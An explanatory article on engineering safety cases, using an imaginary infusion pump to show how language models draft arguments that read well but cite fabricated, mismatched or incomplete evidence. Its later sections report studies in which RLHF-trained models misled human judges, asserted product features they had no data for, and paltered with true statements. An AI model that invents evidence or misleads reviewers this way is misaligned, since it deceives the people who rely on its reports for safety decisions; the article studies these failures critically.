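# Fluent but unsupported safety arguments from language models, and the biases of the people who review them

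## What is a safety case, and what is its reviewer supposed to check?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The system might be a railway signal, an oil platform, an airliner or a hospital pump. Many engineers use the definition in *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra: documented evidence that makes "a convincing and valid argument that a system is adequately safe" for a particular application and setting. The broader term, *assurance case*, also covers security, reliability and other critical properties.

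*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces safety cases to three British industrial disasters: the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. According to Bishop and colleagues, companies used to follow accepted standards and took compliance to mean that a system was safe. That works well when the technology is stable and people have long experience with it. For a safety case, the company must go further and explain why its particular system, used in a particular way, is safe enough.

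The rail, car, nuclear, aviation, oil and gas, defence and medical industries all use safety cases. In 2014, the US Food and Drug Administration issued guidance asking makers of infusion pumps to submit one for approval, according to *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018).

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the pump refuses a dose above the limit". Evidence consists of facts about the system, such as what happened when testers tried to program a dose above the limit. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the top claim, usually through several layers of smaller claims.

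Weinstock and Goodenough (2009), in *Towards an Assurance Case Practice for Medical Devices*, compare an assurance case to a trial. A jury will have reasonable doubts if it hears the prosecutor's argument but sees no evidence, and it will struggle to connect a box of fingerprints and DNA results to the defendant if it hears no argument.

Evidence about a product typically comes from design analysis, ordinary tests, statistical reliability tests or field experience. The arguments built on it differ in strength. All else being equal, Bishop and colleagues prefer a deterministic argument, such as a formal proof or a test of every possible input, to a probabilistic one, and a probabilistic one to a qualitative one, such as an appeal to the skill of the staff. Engineers also loosely call a test report "evidence", although strictly the evidence is what happened in the test. This is usually harmless,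 but it does harm when the report is wrong or there was no test.

### An infusion pump in Goal Structuring Notation

An infusion pump delivers medicine into a patient's bloodstream at a rate that a caregiver programs. Delivering too much too fast, called over-infusion, can kill. Weinstock and Goodenough describe the usual safeguards, which include a drug library with minimum and maximum doses. Pumps for painkillers let patients press a button for an extra dose, so they also have to stop patients from pressing it too often. Weinstock and Goodenough wrote part of a safety case for an imaginary pump but did not develop the branch on over-infusion. The fragment below fills in such a branch for another imaginary pump, using invented figures.

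It uses Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram notation that came out of the University of York in the early 1990s. In GSN a rectangle holds a *goal*, which is a claim. A parallelogram holds a *strategy*, a short description of how the author divides a goal into smaller ones. A circle holds a *solution*, which is a reference to an item of evidence. Authors can also attach *context*, which fixes the scope and the meaning of terms, and *assumptions*, which they deliberately leave without support. In words, the diagram looks like this:

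- G1 (goal): Over-infusion is adequately controlled.
- C1 (context for G1): The pump runs software version 4.2 and treats adults on general wards. Over-infusion means delivery above the maximum rate in the drug library. It counts as adequately controlled if the pump has a working safeguard against every credible cause.
- S1 (strategy): Argue over each cause in the hazard log. The log lists three: a nurse programs too high a rate, the motor runs too fast, or the patient asks for extra doses too often.
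- A1 (assumption for S1): The log lists every credible cause.
- G2 (goal): The pump refuses any programmed rate above the library's maximum. Solution Sn1: dose-limit test report.
- G3 (goal): The pump stops if its motor runs faster than the programmed rate. Solution Sn2: motor-fault test report.
- G4 (goal): The pump ignores the patient's button until the lockout time has passed. Solution Sn3: lockout test report.

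Arrows run from G1 through S1 to G2, G3 and G4, and from each of those to its solution. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group defines the arrows in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional network. An author who draws the upper arrows asserts that G2, G3 and G4, if true, are enough to establish G1, and one who draws an arrow from G4 to Sn3 asserts that the evidence in the lockout report is enough to establish G4. The working group states that these are only assertions, and that putting an argument into GSN does not make it true.

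In the sound version of the example, everything that the fragment relies on is true. Testers took production pumps with version 4.2. They entered a rate above the maximum for each of the 60 drugs in the library, and the pump refused all 60. They forced the motor to run fast 200 times, at different speeds, and the pump stopped every time. They pressed the patient's button 500 times during the lockout and no extra dose came out. Nurses, pharmacists and engineers compiled the hazard log together and compared it with incident reports from older pumps, and it does not miss a cause. (The same pump returns later, with worse evidence.)

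### Valid and sound

ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), part 2 of the international standard 15026 on assurance cases, uses two terms from logic. An argument is *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true, and *sound* if it is valid and all its premises are true.

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) explains the difference between a valid argument and a sound one with a textbook example. The argument that Socrates is mortal because all men are mortal and Socrates is a man is valid. If "Socrates" turns out to be a cat, the argument is still valid, but it is unsound because the premise that Socrates is a man is false.

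The top step of the pump argument is valid. C1 defines "adequately controlled" as having a working safeguard against every credible cause, A1 limits the credible causes to the three in the log, and G2, G3 and G4 supply a safeguard for each. If all of these hold, G1 must be true. A reviewer can check this from the page alone. If the author had forgotten G4, the reviewer would see that the log lists three causes and the argument covers only two.

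A reviewer cannot check soundness from the fragment alone. If nobody had run the lockout test and the report did not exist, the fragment would be exactly the same. G4 would still be a clear statement, the circle beneath it would still contain the words "lockout test report", and the step up to G1 would still be valid. To discover such a problem, the reviewer has to ask for the report, read it, and if necessary compare it with the raw test records or with the pump.

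As Hawkins points out, most safety arguments are inductive, so the evidence makes a claim probable without proving it. Two hundred successful stops, for example, do not guarantee that the next one will succeed. Strict validity therefore suits some steps, typically those that split a claim into parts, better than others. At the remaining steps, the reviewer has to apply a looser test and ask whether the evidence is enough to support the claim, assuming it is as the author describes. This takes engineering knowledge, but the reviewer can still start from the text of the case. The reviewer cannot establish from the text alone that the author has described the evidence accurately.

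In a realistic example from Weinstock and Goodenough, a pump has to sound an alarm ten to fifteen minutes before its battery runs out. The evidence is a set of tests in which the alarm came on time. But old batteries lose power faster than new ones, and a pump working hard drains its battery sooner, so the results mean little unless the testers used a mixture of new and worn batteries under different loads. A circle labelled "test results" in the diagram looks the same either way, so the reviewer has to find out which batteries and loads the testers used.

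ISO/IEC/IEEE asks for this kind of information in the structure of the case. An evidence item has four parts:

- the artefact itself, for instance a report or a design document;
- the scope within which the evidence applies;
- its uncertainty, including the credibility of the source and the accuracy of the measurements;
- any assumptions that go with it.

For the dose-limit report, a reviewer would want to know who ran the tests, which software version they used, and whether they tried every drug or only a sample. But an author can fill in all four parts and still get them wrong. The standard covers the structure and terminology of assurance cases but sets no requirements for the quality of their contents.

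The definitions also contain a tension. Bishop and colleagues ask for an argument that is convincing and valid, and ISO/IEC/IEEE asks for one that is convincing and sound. Whether an argument is convincing depends partly on who reads it, unlike the truth of its premises.

### Authors and reviewers

The organisation that develops or operates the system normally writes the case and reviews it first. An independent assessor who did not help build the system then looks for weaknesses, and a regulator or certification authority decides whether to accept the case. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, follow the safety engineer Tim Kelly in saying that, for a case to be accepted, the authority should find no major flaws in the reasoning and no major weaknesses in the evidence. This decision can determine whether a project goes ahead. In Australia, for example, an offshore oil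 or gas operator may not build or run a facility without a safety case in force for that stage of its life.

Weinstock and Goodenough suggest that the reviewer check the form of the safety case first. Every element should trace back to the top claim, and every branch should end in evidence or in another case that has already been reviewed. Claims should be statements that can be true or false, and evidence should be named with a noun phrase ("lockout test report", not "the lockout works"). The reviewer then considers whether each claim follows from what is beneath it, and whether the case deals with all the relevant hazards. A reviewer can finish the first step and much of the second without opening a test report.

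Opening every document that a safety case cites may not be practical. Yu and colleagues cite an air traffic control case that may exceed 500 pages and refers to nearly 400 supporting documents. At half a day per document, one person would need about 200 working days to read them. Even small systems produce large cases. Weinstock and Goodenough's case covered only how a caregiver programs one pump, and they found its diagram hard to read on a single very large sheet of paper. Reviewers also tend to know much less about the system than its developers do, and people who write safety cases often forget this.

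So reviewers have to choose which documents to open and how hard to push, and two biases can affect the choice.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, notice and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. A reviewer who expects a medical pump to be safe may read the tests it passed closely but skim a nurse's complaint about it. Critics have worried about confirmation bias in safety cases for years, particularly since the Nimrod accident of 2006.

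Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Someone who does this will follow the machine's errors and miss whatever it leaves out.

### Language models as authors and reviewers

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, came into this work mainly because people make mistakes and because safety cases are expensive to produce. Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, surveyed the proposals for NASA and found 14 works. Seven used models to write arguments or parts of them. Six used them to suggest defeaters, which are specific doubts that would undermine a claim, its evidence or the step between them if they were true. Four used them to translate parts of an argument into a formal language for further analysis. (Some works did more than one of these.)

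Eight of the 14 papers described a study of how well the idea worked, but none of these studies persuaded Graydon and Lehman. Several tested whether a model could reproduce an argument or a set of defeaters that people had already written, but the examples were small, came from academic papers, and were older than the models' training data, so a model might have been repeating what it had seen. Graydon and Lehman found no evidence of an ability that carries over to full safety arguments in any industry.

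Yu and colleagues then tried using language models as reviewers. They turned established review criteria into formal rules, put the rules into prompts, and had four models, all since superseded, review safety cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. The models found and described some real quality problems. But they also sometimes made things up, and some of their comments were too general to help a developer, so the researchers recommended keeping a human reviewer.

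Practitioners' interest has not depended on these results. Graydon and Lehman quote a roadmap in which the US Federal Aviation Administration expects that software can generate the documents that support certification, and people have since used a model to produce a 208-page licensing draft for a nuclear reactor. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, expects that engineers, who now have to justify using AI on an assurance case, will in future have to justify not using it.

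## How can a safety argument read well and still support nothing?

A hollow argument has the structure and wording that reviewers expect of a safety case, but its evidence is missing, is invented or doesn't support its claims. This can happen in at least seven ways, illustrated below with the infusion pump from the previous section. Each example changes or adds one line in the sound fragment, then gives a check that exposes the fault.

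### Invented evidence and borrowed evidence

Fabricated evidence is a cited test, report, standard clause or result that does not exist, or that the author has misreported. In the flawed pump case, this line sits under G4, the goal that the pump ignores the patient's button until the lockout time has passed:

- Sn3: Lockout test report LT-114 (500 presses, no early doses).

Nobody ran this test, and LT-114 does not exist. The line may look more trustworthy than the one in the sound version because it is more specific than "lockout test report". A reviewer can expose it by asking for LT-114 and the raw records, such as the pump's event log from the reported date of the test. The report alone is not enough because a language model can write a test report as easily as it can cite one.

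*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha et al., 2026) describes familiar failures of hazard-analysis tools that use language models without safeguards. Such a tool may cite a safety standard that does not apply or does not exist, or write a constraint too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". A reviewer can catch an invented standard by looking it up, but needs more knowledge to recognise that a real one does not apply to the system under review.

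Evidence can also be real but belong to another version, configuration or environment:

- Sn1: Dose-limit test report DL-072 (60 drugs, 60 refusals).

The report exists and its figures are correct. But the testers used software version 3.8, and the developers rewrote the dose-limit check for version 4.2. The reviewer can find this mismatch by comparing the version, settings and surroundings in the report with the context in C1. If they differ, the author has to explain why the result still holds.

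Manufacturers have a reason to reuse evidence, since a new pump often shares most of its parts with an old one. But the US Food and Drug Administration says in *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014) that "any newly developed device should have its own unique safety case" (quoted in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, 2026).

### Evidence is not an artefact

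Sometimes the author names a document where the reader needs a finding:

- Sn2: Motor-fault test report MF-020, approved by the quality manager.

This report is real, it covers version 4.2, and the quality manager did approve it, but it records that the pump kept running in 9 of the 200 tests. The reviewer exposes the problem by asking the author to complete the sentence "The testers found that…" and comparing the answer with the report.

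Graydon and Lehman's slogan against this habit is that evidence is not an artefact. The reasoning behind it is in an earlier NASA memorandum that they wrote with others, *Towards a Coherent View of Evidence in Safety Assurance* (McCardel, Holloway and colleagues, 2023), which gives the example of a rock on the floor beyond a broken window. Strictly, the evidence is the fact that the rock is there, and a photograph of the rock is only evidence of that fact. The rock also has to be evidence *of* something. For example, it might help to show what broke the window or what scratched the floor.

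McCardel and colleagues therefore treat every appeal to evidence as a short argument, which a reviewer can write out in four steps:

1. State the evidence as a proposition X, which can be true or false.
2. State the conclusion Y in the same way.
3. Imagine a smart, well-informed opponent who accepts X but rejects Y. List the background beliefs that this opponent might dispute.
4. Combine X and the background beliefs into an argument for Y, with a qualifier such as "likely" that matches the strength of the support.

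For the motor test, X is "the pump stopped in 191 of 200 tests" and Y is "the pump stops if its motor runs faster than the programmed rate". The gap is now obvious, because the pump failed to stop in nine tests. In the sound version, where the pump stopped all 200 times, the opponent has to find a different objection, and might ask whether the testers included worn motors or whether their way of forcing the motor resembles a real fault. Everyone can skip these questions when the evidence appears only as a circle labelled "motor-fault test report".

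McCardel and colleagues apply the method to an aircraft. A safety case might cite the fact that engineers conducted a hazard assessment as evidence that they identified and characterised the hazards adequately. But the team may have lacked experience, the designers may have changed the aircraft afterwards, or the crew may not react to a hazard as the team assumed.

Ordinary usage in the field makes the mistake easy. According to *"Evidence" Under a Magnifying Glass*, what safety engineers call evidence includes processes for finding things out, the information those processes produce, and documents. OMG, an industry body that publishes modelling standards, treats artefacts such as reports and plans as the "main evidentiary support" in its model of an assurance case. Weinstock and Goodenough's advice to name evidence with a noun phrase also encourages it, since "lockout test report" cannot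 be true or false. Their rule is still useful because it stops authors from hiding an unsupported claim in an evidence circle. An author can follow both pieces of advice by naming the report and writing the finding next to it. The finding may still be false, even if it is as clear as the one in the line about LT-114.

### A safety argument is not a big tree

Graydon and Lehman's other slogan is that a safety argument is not a big tree. They adapted it from the computer graphics pioneer Alvy Ray Smith, who insisted that a pixel is not a little square. Screens often display a pixel as a square, but the pixel is a sample of the image at one point. Similarly, engineers often draw a safety argument as a tree of boxes, but the argument is the reasoning about the system, and someone can draw a tidy tree without doing that reasoning.

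The simplest way to do so is to add a sub-claim that restates its parent:

- G4.1 (under G4): The lockout function prevents extra doses during the lockout period.

The tree is now one level deeper, but the argument is no stronger. The reviewer can ask whether a person who doubts G4 could still accept G4.1. Here nobody could, so the reviewer should cross out G4.1 and see what evidence remains for G4. A definition can also make an unsupported claim look supported. If C1 counted over-infusion as "adequately controlled" whenever the pump has passed the manufacturer's release process, G1 would be true of every pump the company sells.

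A generic breakdown is harder to spot:

- S1: Argue over hardware faults, software faults and programming errors by staff.

These three branches would suit almost any infusion pump, and the author may have good evidence for all of them. But this pump has a button for the patient, and a patient pressing it too often is neither a pump fault nor a staff action, so the case leaves out G4 and the lockout test. The reviewer will not find the omission by working down the tree, so it helps to list the hazards from the pump's features, users and incident reports without using the tree, and then look for each one in the case.

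General models of infusion pumps are useful starting points. The one that *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) builds on covers features and hazards found across infusion pumps, and its creators warned that no single device has all of those features. An author who copies hazards from such a model can include some that the pump does not have and miss others that it does. According to the FDA guidance, the hazards depend on the individual pump's design, its environment and the conditions of use. Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*, give examples that go beyond broken parts: misleading alarms, late detection of a blocked tube, staff working under time pressure, and patients who are unusually sensitive to a drug.

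Gangopadhyay and colleagues also reviewed 90 papers on language models in safety engineering, published between 2023 and 2026. Studies that relied on prompting alone found that models quickly produced useful candidate hazards. The same studies repeatedly reported that the models missed rare hazards, produced generic or duplicate entries, left assumptions unstated and suggested weak safeguards. One likely reason is that the facts about a particular device are usually in the company's private files and were never in the model's training data.

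Graydon and Lehman give a real example of text with the right form and the wrong subject. Google displayed an AI overview for a search about safety cases for "PES", which presumably meant programmable electronic systems, such as the computer that controls a pump. The overview expanded PES as "Personal Protective Equipment". It then listed claims, evidence, arguments and inferences as the parts of a safety case, gave some steps for building one, and ended with masks, gloves and full body suits. This is only one search result, and the masks make the mistake easy to spot. But apart from the expansion and the closing remarks on clothing, most of the overview would pass as advice about programmable electronics, or about anything else.

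Researchers can make the same mistake when they test models. One group covered by Graydon and Lehman's survey asked a model how many elements a goal structure has and whether a parent can have several children. The answers are in online manuals and have little to do with whether a system is safe.

In *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*, Odu, Belle and Wang had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, write a whole safety case for the part of a self-driving system that predicts where nearby vehicles and pedestrians will go. They compared the result with a case they had written themselves. The average similarity in meaning was 0.82 out of a maximum of 1 when the prompt included a description of the system, a worked example and rules for the notation, and 0.21 when it contained only the request.

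The extra information brought the text much closer to the human version, but similar wording is a poor measure of support. A pump case that cites the imaginary LT-114 differs from the sound pump case by only a few characters, so it would score almost as high as a perfect copy. Odu and colleagues acknowledge that Apollo's developers have not reviewed the human version, and they plan a study where people assess the generated cases directly.

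### Missing counter-evidence

An argument can also rest on true statements and leave out the facts that count against it:

- Sn3: Lockout test report LT-090 (500 presses, no early doses).

LT-090 is real, the testers used version 4.2, and the numbers are right. But during a hospital trial, nurses reported three early doses, each shortly after a battery change. Their reports are in the company's complaints file, but the safety case does not mention them. Checking the citation would only confirm that LT-090 supports G4. The reviewer also has to search outside the case, in complaints, incident databases and abandoned test runs, and ask the author where contrary evidence was sought, and by whom.

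The human-written safety case for Apollo shows how easily an argument can read well and still support nothing. Odu and colleagues followed a method that includes a log of erroneous behaviour, but they left the log out of the argument because they assumed there had been no such behaviour. They stated this openly, and the case was a research exercise without live driving or simulation data. Still, two of the researchers reviewed the first draft on nine criteria, including clarity, good form and the presence of counter-evidence, and gave it an average score of 1.28, where 1 is the best mark and 5 the worst. The case also required the system to predict the future position of obstacles with an average error of one millimetre, which is clear and testable but hardly believable for a pedestrian about to cross a road.

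The notation allows authors to disclose evidence against their claims. OMG's model, for example, lets an author attach an artefact to a claim as counter-evidence. Graydon and Lehman want researchers to answer 14 questions, including whether using a language model makes people more or less likely to notice counter-evidence.

### Lost qualifiers

The last fault is a claim that is slightly stronger than its evidence:

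- G3: The pump stops immediately if its motor runs too fast.

Suppose the testers found that the pump stops within four seconds once the motor runs more than 10% above the programmed rate. The author has changed "within four seconds" to "immediately" and left out the 10% threshold. If the motor runs 8% too fast, the pump may not stop at all. A reviewer can catch this by comparing the claim with the sentence it came from and checking every number, condition and hedge.

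Bloomfield measured how often a model loses this kind of detail. In a trial he reported in 2025, Google's Gemini Pro translated 285 claims from real, anonymised safety cases into a simple logical form with a subject, a verb and an object, so that software could reason about them. The model then translated each logical statement back into English for comparison with the original.

| Result | Claims | Share |
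|---|---|---|
| Direct match | 101 | about 35% |
| Small differences, same meaning | 148 | about 52% |
| Meaning altered or lost | 36 | about 13% |

In one claim, the model shortened "socio-technical-financial-political complexities" to "complexities". In another, it dropped the phrase "necessary to support safe operations". Some changes were less serious, such as shortening "as low as reasonably practicable" to ALARP, an abbreviation that British safety engineers use every day.

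A 13% rate matters more in a long argument than for a single claim. If one claim in eight changed at random, a branch with ten claims would have about a three in four chance of containing an altered one. In the trial, though, the model did well on simple declarative sentences and badly on complex clauses and on titles without a verb, so an engineer could pick out many of the risky claims in advance. Bloomfield expected better instructions to help, and stronger models have replaced the one he used. The trial tested translation into a very restrictive format, so the 13% does not estimate how often a model distorts a claim when drafting a safety case in English.

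Translating back can also hide an error. One of the 285 items was the phrase "Threat assessment by system architecture", which has no verb, so the model had to supply one. Bloomfield considers what would happen if the right verb were "is performed" and the model chose "is adequate". Translating the logical statement back would then give "Threat assessment by system architecture is adequate". This would match the logic, but the match would show only that the second translation was faithful to the first. The original has no verb to contradict "is adequate", so comparing the two sentences would not help much unless the reader knew what the author meant.

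"Is adequate" is a much stronger claim than "is performed", because it means that somebody did the assessment well enough, not just that they did it. McCardel and colleagues found the same leap from conducting an aircraft hazard assessment to characterising the hazards adequately. The trial relied on comparing the original with the back-translation, so some errors of this kind may have been counted among the 148 claims that kept their meaning.

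### Older fallacies and what language models change

People wrote hollow arguments long before they had language models. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), examined three real safety cases, two for European air traffic management and one for storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay. Two of the researchers read each case independently, marked reasoning that seemed faulty, and then agreed on a final list. They found 29 fallacies in nine pages of one air traffic case, 14 in two pages of the other, and two in the 22-page waste case. (Both air traffic cases were preliminary.)

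The nine-page case included a claim that there was sufficient direct evidence that the design of the flight crew training was valid. Only one of the four supporting statements was relevant. The other three were just statements that someone had specified various parts of the training. The argument in the two-page case was that the whole airspace was safe because each region was, which left out aircraft passing from one controller to another.

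Greenwell and colleagues combined these findings with five general lists of fallacies, mostly by philosophers, and arrived at 33 fallacies in eight categories:

- circular reasoning
- diversionary arguments, which bury a weak claim in irrelevant material
- fallacious appeals, for example to an irrelevant authority
- mathematical fallacies
- unsupported assertions
- anecdotal arguments, which show that a claim holds only in some circumstances
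- omission of key evidence
- linguistic fallacies, such as vagueness and ambiguity

The taxonomy covers most of the faults in the pump case. The matches below are approximate, because Greenwell and colleagues grouped fallacies by the type of argument they appear in.

| Fault in the pump case | Closest fallacies in the taxonomy | What a language model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated evidence | None | Inventing a report takes seconds and needs no dishonest author |
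| Evidence for another version, configuration or environment | Unrepresentative sample; oversimplification | Depends on which files the model receives |
| Document in place of a finding | Irrelevant premise | Every circle can have a plausible title |
| Sub-claim that restates its parent | Circular argument; circular definition | Extra levels cost almost nothing |
| Generic breakdown | Omission of key evidence; fallacious composition | A list that suits any pump is the easiest to produce |
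| Counter-evidence left out | Ignoring available counter-evidence; arguing from ignorance | Complaints that nobody supplies will be missing |
| Qualifier dropped or strengthened | Suppressed quantification; ambiguity; vagueness | Each rewording is another chance to lose one |

"Arguing from ignorance" means treating a lack of evidence against a claim as support for it. Greenwell and colleagues make an exception for an author who has searched thoroughly for such evidence and found none. For the pump, an author who had read the whole complaints file could reasonably write "we know of no early doses", but one who had never opened it could not.

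Human authors can commit all seven faults, but language models make them easier to commit, because an engineer who wants to pad a safety case with generic hazards and restated claims no longer has to write them. The evidence that models also make hollow arguments more common is weaker. The papers in Gangopadhyay and colleagues' review repeatedly report generic entries and missed hazards, but a fair comparison would need people and models to write cases for the same systems from the same files. Human authors don't set a high standard, judging by the 29 fallacies in nine pages.

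The taxonomy has limits as a checklist. In the nine-page case, the two reviewers marked 15 and 18 fallacies, with only four in common. This was partly because one of them stopped marking a faulty step that kept recurring, but they also disagreed about which wording was ambiguous. They studied the form of each argument and did not try to judge whether the system was safe. A reader who checks only form can find a circular argument but could not discover that the testers used version 3.8 of the pump's software.

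Greenwell and colleagues' list of fallacies has no entry for fabricated evidence. They assumed that safety arguments do not contain deliberate attempts at deception, so they removed the "malicious" fallacies. They also removed "style over substance", which they classed as an emotional appeal, and wishful thinking, which they thought unlikely to appear openly in a safety case. In 2006 it was reasonable to treat an invented test report as fraud, and so as something rare and outside the study of bad reasoning. But a language model can invent one while completing a document for an engineer who does not want to deceive anyone and may not know that no real report exists.

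## Why do language models write unsupported arguments, and how often?

When a language model drafting the infusion pump's safety case reaches the line "Solution Sn3:", it has to write something after the colon. In most safety cases, a report title comes next, often with a number and a result. The model is therefore likely to write all three, whether or not anyone ran the lockout test. The likelihood depends on how developers trained the model and what the engineer asked it to do.

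### Training to predict likely text

Developers first train a model on a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. The model learns to give high probability to text that resembles the collection. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that we should expect such a model to produce some false statements even if everything in the collection is true.

Their proof compares writing a correct answer with the easier task of recognising one. In outline:

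1. Take questions that each have V acceptable answers and E wrong ones. For someone's birthday, V is 2 (the right date and "I don't know") and E is 364.
2. Set a test in which half the answers are acceptable and half are wrong ones picked at random.
3. Use the language model to mark the test. An answer passes if the model gives it a probability above 1/E.
4. Compare how often the model marks wrongly with how often it writes a wrong answer itself.

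The following inequality links the two rates:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in marking) − V/E − δ

The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies at that threshold. It is normally small after pretraining, because a model with a large δ could improve its training score just by rescaling its probabilities. If δ is zero and the model marks 10% of the birthday test wrongly, it will write a wrong birthday at least 19% of the time.

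Models make few marking errors on subjects with a pattern, such as spelling. Birthdays have no pattern, so a model can't work out a date it didn't learn in training. Kalai and his co-authors asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. They show that for arbitrary facts like this, the error rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong.

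A test report's number is arbitrary, like a birthday. A model can't infer from knowledge of infusion pumps whether the lockout report is LT-090 or LT-114, or whether it exists, and the manufacturer's files were probably never in the training data. But engineers cite reports in a very regular format, which a model can learn from public examples. This would explain why a model gets the form of a citation right more reliably than the fact behind it, although Kalai's group did not study safety cases.

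A model can learn the form of a safety case from imaginary systems. For a master's thesis at the German Aerospace Center, *Large Language Models (LLMs) to Support Systematic Safety Assessments*, Zambou Zambou (2025) used a large model to write safety analyses and matching safety cases, then trained a much smaller model on them. The smaller model wrote safety cases for three parts of an autonomous vehicle, and according to the thesis, these cases corresponded well to the analyses it was given. This skill is useful, but such examples cannot teach a model to check whether a test took place.

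Researchers disagree about whether such errors are inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of them on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise output "I don't know". The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the program avoids errors by declining almost every question. Declining is often right in a safety case; for example, "No lockout test report supplied" would be a good entry under G4.

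### Scoring that rewards a guess

After pretraining, developers train the model further to follow instructions and give useful answers. This corrects some falsehoods, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. But developers also compare models on benchmarks, most of which give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being correct therefore scores 0.3 points on average, which is more than the model would get for answering "I don't know".

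Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its marking scheme might still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer containing invented details. A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when it is uncertain.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question and deduct t/(1−t) points for a mistake. With a threshold of 90%, the deduction is nine points. The model that is 30% sure would then lose six points on average by guessing, so it should say that it does not know. They want the main benchmarks to adopt this rule, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if every other test rewards guessing.

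This argument is about incentives, and its strength depends on how hard developers optimise for these scores. It is consistent with a known change in GPT-4, whose confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning and matched it less closely afterwards.

A safety case template can create the same incentive. Weinstock and Goodenough's check of a safety case's form requires every branch to end in evidence or in another reviewed case. If nobody opens the evidence, a branch that ends in an invented report passes this check, but one that ends in a blank fails. GSN has a symbol for undeveloped goals, so a writer can mark the gaps honestly, but a draft full of these symbols looks unfinished.

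### Training on human approval

Developers also train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, the developers train a second model to predict those ratings, and they then train the language model to score highly on the predictions. The raters often have no quick way to check whether an answer is true. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a plausible invention can earn a higher reward than an admission of ignorance. People also tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

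Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested the effect on readers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about a long text, or programs it had written. After RLHF, the model convinced people more often but was not correct more often. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. The models are now old, but a safety reviewer with hundreds of supporting documents also has only minutes for many of them.

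In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) then looked at what happens when the model lacks the relevant fact. They set up 1,200 shopping scenarios in which an assistant helps a customer who wants a particular feature, such as 5G. They made three versions of each scenario, 3,600 in total, in which the assistant's private data showed the feature as present, absent or unknown for the cheapest product. They compared Llama-3-8b, a small open model, before and after RLHF aimed at immediate customer satisfaction.

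| Feature in the assistant's data | Claimed the feature was present, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The middle row most closely resembles a safety case with a missing test. Before RLHF, the assistant usually told the customer that the feature was unknown. After RLHF, it did so less than 10% of the time.

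The researchers also tested whether the model had become confused or had only stopped reporting what its data showed. They asked the model about each claim in a multiple-choice question and treated the probability of its answer as its internal belief. RLHF weakened the link between these beliefs and the assistant's statements to customers, which suggests that the model could still identify the doubtful claims.

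The researchers also measured how much different kinds of misleading statement harmed customers' decisions. After RLHF, the most harmful kind was paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression, and its estimated harm had nearly doubled. Leaving out counter-evidence can mislead in the same way. Every sentence in the lockout report is true, but the report ignores three complaints from nurses.

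These experiments show that training for approval can produce unsupported claims, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the setting. Unverified claims rose by 55.6% in the shopping scenarios but by only about 9.4% in a wider set of 2,400 scenarios with 100 kinds of assistant. Developers of current models also train for more than a shopper's immediate satisfaction, so 84.5% is not a reliable estimate of how often a 2026 model would invent a test.

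### A prompt that already contains the conclusion

The top goal of a safety case is the claim that the system is safe. An engineer who asks a language model to write one for a pump is therefore asking it to support that claim, whereas asking "Is this pump safe?" would leave the answer open.

In the Baidu Apollo study, the shorter of Odu and colleagues' two requests to GPT-4o was simply to create a safety case for the prediction component and display it as a tree. It did not mention any evidence or offer the option of concluding that there was too little. A correct reply of "I have no test results for this component" would have scored close to zero for similarity to the human version. The researchers also assumed a good outcome in their own list of documents for the case, where they described the integration tests as "indicating satisfactory system safety" although they worked only from public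 code and papers.

Liang and colleagues tested two kinds of prompt that push a model towards one side. In the first, the assistant had to serve both a user who wanted honest advice and an institution with a commercial interest. Unverified claims rose by about 26% in both GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and every model tested became more misleading overall. The second added a left-wing or right-wing viewpoint to political questions. With the viewpoint added, the share of Llama-3.3-70b's answers containing empty rhetoric rose from 4% to 36%, and the share containing paltering rose from zero to 19%.

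A manufacturer that uses a model to draft its own safety case is in much the same position as the institution. But the experiments used consumer advice and politics, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025. It would be easy to test this directly by giving a model the same pump files with one report missing and asking it either to write the safety case or to assess whether the files support one.

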